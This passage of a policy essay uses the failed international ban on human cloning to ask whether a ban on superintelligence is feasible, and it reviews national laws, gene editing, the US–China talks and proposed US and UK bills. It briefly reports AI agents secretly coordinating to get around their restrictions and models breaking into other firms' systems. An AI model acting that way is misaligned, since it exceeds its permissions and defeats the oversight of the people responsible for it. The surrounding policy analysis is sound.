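By the next year, the experts disagreed among themselves as well as with the governments that did not want a ban. Some saw no point in continuing while states were so divided. Others doubted one of the usual arguments against reproductive cloning, that people would expect a clone to repeat the life of the person whose genes they shared. Some members wanted to vote on the working group's statement, but the chair refused because the committee had always decided by consensus. UNESCO therefore decided against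 a convention by default.

In 2015 the experts tried again, in a broader report on the human genome. They worried that in countries without effective rules, anything unregulated was automatically allowed, much as the *Lotus* presumption implies. The International Bioethics Committee's *Report of the IBC on Updating Its Reflection on the Human Genome* (2015) puts a binding international ban on reproductive cloning first among its recommendations to governments. It also directly rejects state discretion by asking states to give up the possibility of acting alone in engineering the human genome and to work towards a shared global standard.

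The state committee had called the draft "pertinent and timely" that July. Langlois can only speculate about why the committee had become more favourable. The United States had left it, although Germany and Brazil had not. Scientists had derived stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, which may have made a cloned child seem less like science fiction. UNESCO had also given the committees more time and circulated papers in advance. A simpler possible explanation is that a government can praise a recommendation without committing itself to anything. Nobody began drafting a treaty, and the expert committee's programme for 2016–2017 did not mention human cloning.

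### Bargaining rules or the embryo

Langlois blames the way states negotiated. Delegates bargained over national interests, often in short, formal meetings. The public session on cloning in 2011 lasted little more than an hour. The expert committee also treated consensus as unanimity, which gave every member a veto. She contrasts this with the bodies that set industrial standards, where consensus means taking everyone's views into account and trying to reconcile them, so one holdout cannot block a decision.

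She wants governments to compare their laws in workshops, test proposals against imagined cases and make their own pledges. The 2015 Paris climate agreement relies on such national pledges. Governments had also failed for years to agree on rules for business and human rights, until a long process of research, consultation and trials produced principles that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011.

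The outgoing chair of the expert committee gave a different explanation in 2011. He told the state representatives that consensus on a ban would always be impossible because the underlying disagreement was philosophical and concerned the status of the early embryo. Most of the representatives agreed with him. On this view, better meetings could clarify the disagreement but would not produce a consensus.

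The chair's explanation fits the General Assembly better. The Assembly did not need unanimity and twice decided cloning questions by a divided vote, so a veto cannot explain why it failed to produce a treaty. Delegates also had four years to talk. They failed because their disagreement about the embryo led each side to think the other's treaty was worse than no treaty.

But disagreement over the embryo cannot be the whole explanation, because a ban on reproductive cloning only has to forbid placing a cloned embryo in a womb, without defining what an embryo is. The European protocol avoided the question by letting each country define "human being", and UNESCO's experts recommended a ban in 2015 even though governments were as divided over embryos as before. IAP (2013), a network of national science academies, also supported a worldwide ban on reproductive cloning that left out research cloning.

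The disagreement about embryos therefore blocked the ban only because some states insisted on settling both questions in one treaty. They had a serious moral reason. They regarded cloned embryos as human beings, and no workshop was likely to change their minds.

Langlois is more convincing about UNESCO. With a looser rule, the experts might well have adopted their statement in 2011, but they could only have advised governments, which would have resumed the same argument. Langlois accepts that her approach might lead to shared resources and voluntary commitments instead of a treaty, and thinks these could do as much to encourage ethical behaviour. They could help a country that wants a cloning law and has none, but they would not bind a country that had decided to license a clinic.

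### The map of national laws

Without a treaty, the rules depend on where a person lives. UNESCO's working group attached a survey of national laws to its 2008 report and warned that it was incomplete, because many countries rely on guidelines or on general protections of human dignity. These examples give an idea of the range:

| Country | Reproductive cloning | Research cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Algeria (2008 law) | Illegal | Illegal |
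| Norway (as of 2005) | Illegal | Illegal |
| Australia (2006 law) | Up to 15 years in prison | Legal with a licence |
| Belgium (2003 law) | One to five years in prison, a fine, or both | Legal within limits |
| China (2021 law) | Up to seven years in prison | Legal under government controls |
| United States | No federal ban; some states prohibit it | No federal ban; state laws differ |

As of 2008, Austrian law prohibited reproductive cloning without mentioning it, because it allowed doctors to use embryos only for fertility treatment, which was itself tightly restricted. In Argentina, a 1997 presidential decree prohibited cloning research, and the provinces of Córdoba and Mendoza passed their own laws.

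China voted against the 2005 declaration but said it opposed reproductive cloning. It wrote that position into its criminal law after a Chinese scientist caused an international scandal in 2018 by announcing the birth of gene-edited twins. Since March 2021, Article 336-1 of the Criminal Law has made it a crime to implant a cloned or gene-edited human embryo in a person or an animal. The penalty is up to three years in prison in serious cases and three to seven years in especially serious ones.

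The United States voted for the declaration but has no federal ban. The House of Representatives passed bills against all human cloning in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate did not. Many senators wanted to ban only reproductive cloning, which opponents of all cloning would not accept, so neither version became law. The Food and Drug Administration claims authority over any attempt to clone a person and would refuse permission on present evidence. But it regulates safety, so an American clinic could ask for its approval if cloning became safe.

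## What the absence of human clones shows about restraint

No binding worldwide rule forbids cloning a person, but as of December 2026 nobody has confirmed the birth of a clone. Doctors have not confirmed that any living person is a clone, according to Vilnius University's *Biotechnologist Dr Barasa*. In July 2026 the anti-ageing influencer Bryan Johnson announced that he had cloned himself "as a newborn", but he had only turned some of his own cells into stem cells in a dish (Landymore, 2026, *Bryan Johnson Says He's Cloned Himself "As a Newborn"*).

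Opponents of a ban on superintelligence often say it would be pointless because somebody would build it anyway. Many people once said the same about cloning. The absence of human clones looks like a good reply, but its strength depends on why nobody has cloned a person.

### Cloning as a precedent

In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, Anthony Aguirre (2024) of the Future of Life Institute lists human cloning among the technologies that humanity has chosen either not to develop or to stop advancing, along with inheritable genetic engineering, eugenics and advanced bioweapons.

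He argues that AI better than people at most intellectual tasks may be only a few years away, and that people could lose control of it or die out. He thinks weaker systems that people can understand and control could provide nearly all the benefits people want. Those systems would still be disruptive, but good governance might manage them. He therefore wants hard limits on the computation used to train and run AI. He also claims that the world is able to set such limits, and cloning supports that claim.

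Physicist Richard Seed, who planned to open a cloning clinic, wrote in *WIRED* magazine in 1998: "Cloning is inevitable. If I don't do it, someone else will." On its February 2001 cover, the magazine predicted a human clone within twelve months. Michael Bishop, president of a company that held cloning patents, told *WIRED* that somebody was already doing it and that it was "too bloody easy". Karpf, who collected these forecasts in a 2024 essay, hears the same argument from AI executives who say that if their company doesn't build artificial general intelligence, another will. He thinks calling a technology inevitable lets its supporters avoid explaining why anyone should want it.

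Seed's mistake shows that "someone else will" is not always true. But people may leave a technology alone because they refuse to build it, because they can't, or because hardly anyone wants it. The absence of human clones would be encouraging for a ban on superintelligence only if people had refused to make them.

*Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book that calls for such a ban, makes a broader argument without mentioning cloning. It notes that private companies may not enrich uranium without government oversight, however useful the energy would be, and that every American state licenses hairdressers. These examples show that a government can slow an industry at home, but not that every government will.

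### Difficulty and danger

For the first sixteen years after the news about Dolly, technical difficulty is enough to explain why there were no human clones. Researchers could put a new nucleus into a human egg, but the resulting cells divided only a few times, according to Greely's *Human reproductive cloning* (2020). Nobody could make a cloned human embryo when Seed called cloning inevitable. The South Korean scientist Hwang Woo Suk reported making them in 2004, but his results were fraudulent. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon made stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, after practicing for years on more than 15,000 monkey eggs.

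A cloned embryo must also survive pregnancy. The best evidence on this comes from monkeys that researchers in Shanghai cloned with the method that produced Dolly. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Successfully Clone Monkeys, Breaking New Ground in a Controversial Field* gives the figures for 2018, and Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application*, give those for rhesus monkeys:

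| Attempt | Embryos transferred | Surrogates | Live births | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-tailed macaques from fetal cells (2018) | 79 | 21 | 2 | 2 |
| Long-tailed macaques from adult cells (2018) | 181 | 42 | 2 | 0 |
| Rhesus monkeys, standard method (2024) | 484 | 96 | 1 | 0 |
| Rhesus monkeys, modified method (2024) | 11 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

Altogether, the researchers used 166 surrogates to produce three monkeys that survived. Two monkeys were born from adult cells, and neither lived. That result matters most to anyone who wants to clone himself, because he would have to use adult cells.

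The modified method gave the cloned embryo a healthier placenta by using the outer layer of an ordinary fertilized embryo. Doing the same in humans would use up a fertilized human embryo for each clone, which would offend many people who already object to research cloning. The researchers also had to create 113 cloned embryos to get one healthy monkey, and Mu-ming Poo, who directs the Shanghai institute, says in Scientific American's *Meet ReTro, the First Cloned Rhesus Monkey to Reach Adulthood* that "we have not solved the efficiency of cloning".

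Since 2018, a human clone has probably been possible, but only for someone willing to put dozens of women through pregnancies that would mostly fail. Low success rates alone haven't stopped companies from cloning dogs and livestock for paying customers, and Greely mentions a champion polo team that rides cloned ponies. People are less willing to accept the failures in human cloning because they would happen to women and children.

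### Laws and professional norms

National bans cannot fully explain the absence of human clones. Many countries never passed one, and Greely knew of no attempt in any of them. Clonaid, a company belonging to a religious movement that believes aliens created humanity, ran a laboratory in West Virginia until the Food and Drug Administration stopped it. This made the company move to the Bahamas, but there is no good evidence that it produced a clone there either.

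Professional norms reach further than national laws, because scientists everywhere depend on colleagues, journals and employers. Karpf illustrates this with a short story from *WIRED* in which university biologists secretly clone a child. He objects that in a real university, the whole team would have to deceive its ethics board and falsify its annual reports. Everyone would lose their jobs if the truth came out, and the junior researchers would never find new ones. The team would also struggle to raise money, because President Clinton had cut off federal funds for human cloning and private investors rarely pay for basic research whose results nobody can predict.

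The best evidence for norms is the behaviour of those most able to clone a person. Mitalipov did not try to start a pregnancy with his embryos. Other laboratories soon repeated his work and, as far as Greely could tell, didn't try either. Poo said in 2018 that no barrier to cloning primates remained, but that "society will not permit" anyone to extend the work to humans.

These scientists may have been obeying a norm, or may have thought the procedure was too dangerous. The two are hard to separate because danger is the main reason for the norm. If cloning became safe and scientists still refused to do it, that would be much better evidence that norms alone can restrain research.

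### Demand

Greely was more surprised that people had stopped announcing plans to clone someone than that no cloned baby had been born. In the years after Dolly the sheep was cloned, Seed, Clonaid and two fertility doctors, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, all announced such plans. By 2020, nobody did. Difficulty can't explain this, because cloning was much closer to working by then, and neither can legislation, because the laws had hardly changed in two decades.

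Weaker demand probably explains part of the absence of human clones. In 2007 scientists first made stem cells from ordinary human body cells, which removed much of the medical purpose of research cloning, so fewer laboratories had a reason to perfect the technique that reproductive cloning also needs. Gene editing drew public attention away from cloning too. In Live Science's *Why haven't we cloned a human yet?*, Greely adds that people know from identical twins that a clone would be a different person. But he admits that grieving parents and self-absorbed billionaires still exist, and he calls the silence "a real mystery".

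Demand for human cloning may also return in another form. In 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that John Schloendorn, founder of the startup R3 Bio, had pitched "brainless clones" as backup bodies, according to an extract published by the Center for Genetics and Society. R3 Bio says it is developing brainless monkey "organ sacks" to replace animal testing, and names the billionaire Tim Draper among its investors. Silicon Canals reported that the company called any allegation that it intends to create human clones "categorically false".

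### Secrecy

Somebody might have secretly cloned a child, but those who claimed success gave no proof. Clonaid announced a baby called Eve in December 2002 and claimed 14 clones by 2004, but never allowed independent tests. Hitt reported in *Identifying Eve* that scientists doubted the first claim partly because nobody had yet cloned a primate and Clonaid had not produced even a photograph. Antinori said in 2004 that at least three cloned babies had been born and that he had only advised, but the Center for Genetics and Society found no evidence to support him.

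It is very unlikely that anyone secretly cloned a human before 2013, because the best laboratories could not yet make a usable embryo. Secret cloning is somewhat more plausible now, but it would require skilled embryologists, many eggs and perhaps dozens of surrogates, and everyone involved would have to keep quiet.

Difficulty therefore explains why there were no human clones in the early years. Since then, danger, professional norms and weak demand have reinforced one another in discouraging cloning. The absence of human clones does not show whether people would hold back from something safe and profitable only because others disapproved.

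### He Jiankui and the gene-edited babies

Gene editing is a harder test of norms than cloning, because it is easier to do and offers parents more. The tool CRISPR lets scientists change chosen genes in an embryo, and the child can pass the changes on to their own children. He Jiankui, the scientist behind China's 2018 scandal over gene-edited twins, used CRISPR to try to protect the girls from HIV. A third edited baby was born the following year.

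Many people had warned against creating gene-edited babies, and Scientific American's *CRISPR-Edited Babies Arrived, and Regulators Are Still Racing to Catch Up* describes why the warnings failed. There was no international moratorium. China prohibited the practice but had no penalties for it. Scientific conferences had urged caution, but so vaguely that He Jiankui could claim to have followed the criteria a panel of American experts had published in 2017.

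The punishments came after He Jiankui's gene-edited babies were born. In March 2019 China introduced fines of up to $15,000 and five-year research bans, and at the end of the year a court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison. In 2021 it became a crime to implant edited embryos.

Why others held back is less clear. In June 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he intended to create more edited babies, although it was unclear whether Russian law allowed this. In July the head of the World Health Organization said no country's regulators should allow such work yet. By October Rebrikov had agreed to wait for his health ministry's approval. He Jiankui's prison sentence can't have caused this, because it came two months later. The international outcry and the need for official permission are more likely explanations.

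Scientists also disagreed about what kind of rule should come next. In March 2019, researchers and ethicists from seven countries proposed that each state voluntarily adopt a pause of perhaps five years. In April, 62 scientists and industry representatives asked the American government to lead a binding global moratorium, but had received no answer by October. Margaret Hamburg, who co-chaired the World Health Organization's committee on gene editing, saw the appeal of a moratorium but asked who had the authority to impose one, how they would enforce it and how they would know when to end it.

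In May 2025 three organisations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on inheritable gene editing, but some entrepreneurs were already pursuing it. Later that year an American company called Preventive announced about $30 million in funding to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. Another company, Manhattan Genomics, also set out to prevent inherited disease by editing embryos. In June 2026 researchers edited human embryos at the single-cell stage, and other scientists feared this could "open the floodgates" (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*).

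The norm against editing babies therefore survived one serious violation, and the response probably strengthened it. But the norm did not stop He Jiankui, and companies with investors are now challenging it. A norm that holds after one violation may be enough for gene editing, where the immediate harm falls on a few children, but it would not be enough for superintelligence if the first violation could be catastrophic.

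### How far the comparison with AI goes

Superintelligence differs from reproductive cloning in most of the ways that made cloning easy to give up:

| | Reproductive cloning | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | A few doctors and a religious movement | Tens of billions of dollars from single companies |
| Profit | Small, from one pregnancy at a time | Potentially enormous, with profitable products along the way |
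| Military value | Almost none | Potentially decisive |
| Capable actors | Few today, but perhaps many fertility clinics if the method improves | A few companies, mostly in two countries |
| Visibility | A clinic is easy to hide, but a DNA test can identify a clone | A large data centre is hard to hide, but its purpose is harder to see |
| Cost of one violation | Serious harm to a child and surrogates | Possibly a worldwide catastrophe |

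Investment is the most important difference so far. Cloning never had several rich companies racing to achieve it, whereas Microsoft had put $10 billion into OpenAI by early 2023 and Alibaba has since committed more than five times as much to its own plans. Governments held back cloning partly by refusing to pay for it, but AI companies do not depend on public grants. A trained AI system is also easier to reproduce than a clone, because anyone who obtains a copy can run it on other computers, while every clone requires a new pregnancy.

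Public disapproval of AI is also weaker than disapproval of human cloning. Many people find the idea of a cloned child disturbing, but hundreds of millions use chatbots, and the same kinds of chip are used for games and AI research. Supporters of a ban can reply that governments would at first need to control only very large concentrations of chips, leaving ordinary users unaffected. They can also hope that the public will turn against AI as it takes over more jobs.

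Another objection is that no technology can really be controlled worldwide. Fertility medicine partly supports this. Many people opposed in vitro fertilization at first, but it spread around the world, and even Costa Rica effectively lifted its ban in 2016. That same year, a boy was born after American doctors went to Mexico to replace faulty genes outside the nucleus of his mother's egg, a procedure American regulators had effectively blocked. On this view, each society should set conditions for a technology and learn from the results, because a universal ban will only drive the work to wherever the rules are loosest.

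The objection is convincing for treatments that patients want and that become safer with practice. Fertility treatments spread because doctors could show parents healthy children. The objection is much weaker for superintelligence, because countries might not be able to learn from a mistake.

### Other technologies that people held back

Supporters of a ban have better precedents than cloning. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists dozens of technologies that states delayed or abandoned, including some with obvious military value. States considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned radiological "death dust", and treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. Edward Teller's planned bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the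 one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built.

Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is, because weapons that nobody built get less attention than those that exist, and because people tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked. He accepts that cost, technical doubts or bureaucratic quarrels often explain why a technology was abandoned, but in a few cases treaties, public opinion or concern about risk seems to have been decisive.

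These examples show that states sometimes give up powerful technologies. They are weaker evidence that a ban can succeed when it needs every capable state to comply, since most nuclear programmes ended but several states still have nuclear weapons.

Restraint came more easily when a technology took a long time to develop, with an uncertain reward and no profitable products along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. Maas finds these conditions weaker or absent for AI.

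AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* examines three cases in which restraint meant giving up large benefits. Cooling the planet by geoengineering might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, yet opposition from climate scientists and campaigners effectively prevented research. Safety regulation made American nuclear power plants about ten times as expensive to build. During the covid pandemic, trials that deliberately infected volunteers might have made vaccines available more than a month earlier, but ethics boards rarely approve such trials.

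These cases support the idea that disapproval can hold back something extremely valuable, at least when regulators enforce it. But one respected member of a small scientific community can undo a norm that the community has maintained. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years.

AI Impacts sees a weakness in its own examples, because the benefits were often spread too widely for anyone to profit from them. A cooler planet would help billions of people, but nobody could charge them for it. An AI company can charge its customers directly, so it has a stronger incentive to continue. Thousands of scientists have also built careers on AI, so they can no longer agree to avoid the topic as they might have when the field was young.

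Even a norm as strong as the one against nuclear power might not be enough to prevent an uncontrolled superintelligence. Each nuclear plant that isn't built reduces the danger from nuclear waste, but a single violation of a norm against superintelligence could cause the outcome it was meant to prevent.

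## What governments have accepted and refused on superintelligence

If norms alone cannot prevent superintelligence, governments would have to make and enforce rules. So far they have accepted a human rights treaty, a scientific panel and several forums for discussion, but no international limit on how capable an AI system may become.

| Commitment | Type of arrangement | What it obliges states to do about superintelligence |
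|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe's AI convention | Treaty among parties | Consider whether certain uses of AI need a ban |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI | Advice and discussion | Nothing |
| Declaration by 22 countries, September 2026 | Non-binding declaration | Nothing, in law |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Political agreement between two states | Talk to each other |
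| American and British bills | National laws, if they pass | Ban it at home and seek a ban abroad |

### Agreements on AI in general

The Council of Europe, which also produced the protocol against human cloning, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Its parties must ensure that AI use is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty applies fully to public authorities and to companies working for them. For other companies, each state may apply the treaty's rules or choose its own measures with the same aim.

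The treaty's exemptions cover most of the work that could lead to superintelligence. The treaty does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights. A company could therefore get a long way towards superintelligence in its own laboratory before the treaty applied.

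One clause requires each party to assess whether certain uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban. But each state makes its own assessment, and it complies even if it concludes that neither is needed.

The treaty comes into force only after five ratifications, including three by members of the Council. Britain and the United States signed in 2024, while China took no part in the negotiations. Britain had still not ratified it in early 2026. According to Westminster Brief, a peer told the House of Lords at the time that the convention "would set binding duties on the UK".

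In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists to summarise the evidence on AI without prescribing policy. It also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting where governments and others compare approaches. Both deal only with non-military AI, and neither can set limits on it. Like UNESCO's experts on cloning, the panel can advise governments but cannot make them negotiate.

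China wants a permanent world body for cooperation on AI. Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed one in July 2025, possibly to be based in Shanghai, that would coordinate rules and help poorer countries use the technology. A year later, at a conference in Shanghai, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times. Countries that join to get Chinese technology have little reason to ask for limits on it.

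The United States opposes such a body. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The two leading states disagree about whether the world needs an AI organisation, but neither has proposed one that could stop them from building superintelligence.

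### The agreement between Trump and Xi

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation at a summit in May 2026. The talks that followed in September were the first between their governments on AI since Trump returned to office, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). At those talks, American officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

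Xi then visited Washington, and the two countries set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits. They also agreed to open a communication channel for incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Beijing did not immediately comment on the American statements (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026).

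In the name, "super intelligence" means AI as a whole, so it doesn't show that both governments are worried about superintelligence. Trump had told the General Assembly days earlier that artificial intelligence would be renamed "super intelligence", and the White House says both leaders agreed to use the new term. Beijing calls the technology AI. Because the term covers even spam filters, a dialogue about "SI" could cover only deepfakes and chips and never discuss a machine that outperforms people at everything.

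The incident channel is also vague. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough to report through it, or what each side would have to tell the other. If an American system broke into a Chinese bank, the United States might report it within the hour or decide that it did not count as an incident.

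Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The hotline let leaders check whether an alarming event was an attack or an accident, though it did not limit missiles. The channel could be valuable for the same reason, since a government might mistake a runaway AI program for a deliberate attack. The hotline also came less than two months before a treaty banning most nuclear tests, so a modest agreement can accompany a more ambitious one.

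Kratsios wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and he rejected any "globalist scheme of control". The next exchange was due by November 2026, when Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The terms announced in September allowed them to discuss superintelligence there but did not require either country to stop building it.

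### The General Assembly in September 2026

Other governments made stronger statements during the opening week of the UN General Assembly. On Monday, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI, and the UN's scientific panel warned that safeguards on AI were "unravelling". On Tuesday, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" and the presidents of France and Finland pressed for stronger controls, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On Wednesday, the heads of the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

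This account comes from Aguirre (2026), *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. He welcomed the speeches but wanted every country to license AI companies, hold their executives criminally liable for serious harm, and halt work on systems that improve themselves. He also wanted countries to shut unsafe companies out of their markets, and those that refuse to wait for a treaty could start with this.

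Twenty-two countries are about a ninth of the UN's membership. Even if every country endorsed human control, that would not rule out superintelligence, because a developer can promise that its system will obey people. Xi also says AI must remain under human control. Like "inasmuch as" in the 2005 declaration on cloning, "human control" is a phrase that governments with very different policies can all support.

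### The American and British bills

Lawmakers in the United States and Britain have proposed outright bans on superintelligence. The table draws on Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, and on ControlAI's draft of the British bill, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. ControlAI is a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence.

| | United States | Britain |
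|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat | Alex Sobel, a Labour MP |
| What it would ban | AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity | AI that could seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police |
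| Maximum penalty for a person | 20 years in prison | Life in prison |
| Maximum penalty for a company | "Corporate death penalty" | £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus daily fines |
| International duty | Make it US policy to pursue agreements and use measures such as export controls | The Home Secretary must seek a worldwide ban |
| Status | Unveiled on 23 September 2026 | Introduced on 8 September 2026, with a second reading set for 13 November |

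Both definitions differ from the one most researchers use. The American bill would cover a system that only *matches* people across a broad range of tasks, which is closer to artificial general intelligence than to superintelligence. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the test as exceeding human ability. The difference matters because a company could argue that its best model falls short of people in some tasks, while a prosecutor could reply that it already matches them in a broad range of others.

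The British definition depends on what a system could do to the state, regardless of its general intelligence. A specialised hacking program might qualify if it could disable the police and the army, while a brilliant system that could not threaten the authorities would not. A machine that outperformed everyone at everything, however, could probably find a way to threaten them. This definition fits the danger better, but a court would have trouble applying it because nobody can safely test whether a machine could defeat the armed forces.

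Both bills therefore also restrict weaker systems. The American bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. The British draft would require developers to avoid material improvements in an AI's ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology on its own. It would also make pursuing automated AI research a crime, with the same penalties as building superintelligence. Since leading companies already use AI for a growing share of their research, this provision would affect them long before anyone knew whether superintelligence was possible.

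Neither bill is likely to become law soon. Cappelletti reports that the American one has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress, and its sponsors must reintroduce it if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027. Sobel introduced his under a procedure that lets backbench MPs make a short case for a new law. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* that such bills very rarely pass without government support, which his does not have.

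More than 70 British MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue a treaty, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). In October the Welsh nationalist MP Ben Lake planned to call for similar measures in a Commons debate, as Mansfield (2026) reported in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*. Canadian lawmakers are also campaigning for a treaty.

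Other American lawmakers want to control dangerous AI without banning superintelligence. A bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow down or shut off systems that could cause a catastrophe, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe three more bills that would each create a regulator able to block dangerous models. Under these proposals, a superintelligence could be legal if the regulator thought it was safe.

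### What a ban in one country achieves

Sobel says superintelligence would be a "rogue power stationed inside our data centres", and that Britain cannot be sovereign if it allows such a threat. His bill would cover data centres in Britain, but it would not protect the country from a rogue system in Texas or Shenzhen, which could attack British power stations over the internet. The draft allows for this risk by requiring the government to prepare for a superintelligence built abroad.

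Under the draft, nobody would commit an offence solely through activities carried out wholly outside the United Kingdom. A British ban would affect one of the leading developers, Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, but the company could move the work to another country. If it did, the ban would make British laboratories safer but leave the risk to the world about the same.

If the developers stopped instead of moving, the world would be slightly safer. Suppose, as in the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse, that five capable states each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly going ahead. If one of them bans superintelligence and enforces the ban, the chance that at least one state makes the mistake falls from 23% to 19%, which is still a large risk.

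An American ban would achieve much more, because most of the leading companies are American, but the United States would also lose much more if China carried on. Sanders answers that the two countries would need to cooperate, and points out that even Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. That comparison supports a joint agreement, because Reagan kept his missiles while he negotiated. But the bill would have the United States stop before China had promised anything.

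Congress could avoid this problem by passing a conditional ban, which would take effect once China had adopted an equivalent law and both sides could check compliance. This would suit a government that would rather hold back than race, as long as its rival held back too. The British draft would take effect three months after becoming law, whatever other countries did, and the American sponsors' summary of their ban includes no condition about China.

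Stopping first could still be worthwhile for a country with less to lose. ControlAI presents the British ban in its *UK ASI Draft Bill* as "a first step toward an international agreement". Fukuyama recommended roughly the same order for biotechnology, with national rules before international ones. Britain would gain inspectors, legal definitions and experience that other countries could copy, and British diplomats could more easily ask others for restraint if Britain had already accepted it. None of this would force a rival to follow. The draft tells the government to seek a treaty with inspections and with measures to induce outsiders to join, but Britain could not create those measures alone.

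### Why governments disagree

Supporters of a ban think waiting for proof is too dangerous. Sobel told Parliament that no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control. In an article for the defence think tank RUSI, a former British defence secretary compared the threat to nuclear war. Some people who build AI agree. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking only for himself, told the Associated Press that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

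Recent incidents have strengthened their case. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites companies' admissions that their models had broken into other firms' systems, and an episode in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to get around their restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. These incidents are hardly reassuring, and they show that developers can temporarily lose control of today's systems, but they do not show that developers would be unable to regain control of a much more capable one.

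The British government says a ban is not the right approach. In November 2025 it told the Lords that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence but that the possibility must be taken seriously (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). It plans instead to manage the risks as they appear. In a statement to Parliament, Narayan, the minister for AI, promised stronger cyber defences, more independent testing by the government's AI Security Institute and a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

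Doubt about whether superintelligence is possible is a good objection to the bills only because they also restrict existing technology. A ban on building superintelligence would do no harm if nobody could build it. But limits on automated research or hacking ability could delay useful medicines and better cyber defences, and if superintelligence was never possible, the country would have accepted those delays for nothing. Supporters have to show that the danger is likely enough to justify the delays.

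Incident teams are useful for failures that people can survive and repair, such as an AI agent shutting down a hospital's computers. They would be little use against a superintelligence that could evade them, so the government's approach relies on noticing the danger in weaker systems and stopping in time.

Trump gives competition more weight. He has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, and has said that the main thing is to beat China. But his government accepts some control. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has ordered leading developers to hire external safety auditors by the end of 2026, and that the administration already has what amounts to an approval system for new models. The administration objects most firmly to anyone else having authority over American AI. That objection is an argument for letting each state decide,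 and it would apply even to a treaty whose limits the United States wanted for itself.

China's government talks more about control and international institutions, but it distrusts the people who give the strongest warnings. After Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay on the risks of AI, a foreign ministry spokesman said that "fearmongering" would disrupt global AI governance, according to Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026). Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators thought the United States wanted talks because it feared losing its lead, and that they expected it to tighten its restrictions on Chinese AI anyway.

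The American bill would do little to calm that suspicion, because it would have the United States seek an agreement with other countries while using export controls to slow them down. A Chinese official might accept that the controls were meant to prevent a catastrophe, or might see them as another attempt to hold China back, with a new justification. The United States would be more convincing if it had stopped its own companies first, but the bill's opponents say it can't risk doing that.

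### How this differs from the dispute over cloning

The cloning treaty failed mainly because governments disagreed about its scope, and scope is a problem for superintelligence too. Sanders and Casar would ban machines that match people, Sobel would ban machines that could overpower the state, and Trump uses "superintelligence" to mean all AI. Better drafting would not be enough, because superintelligence does not face the near-universal opposition that cloned babies do. Some governments doubt that it is possible or especially dangerous, and others may believe it is both but still want to build it first.

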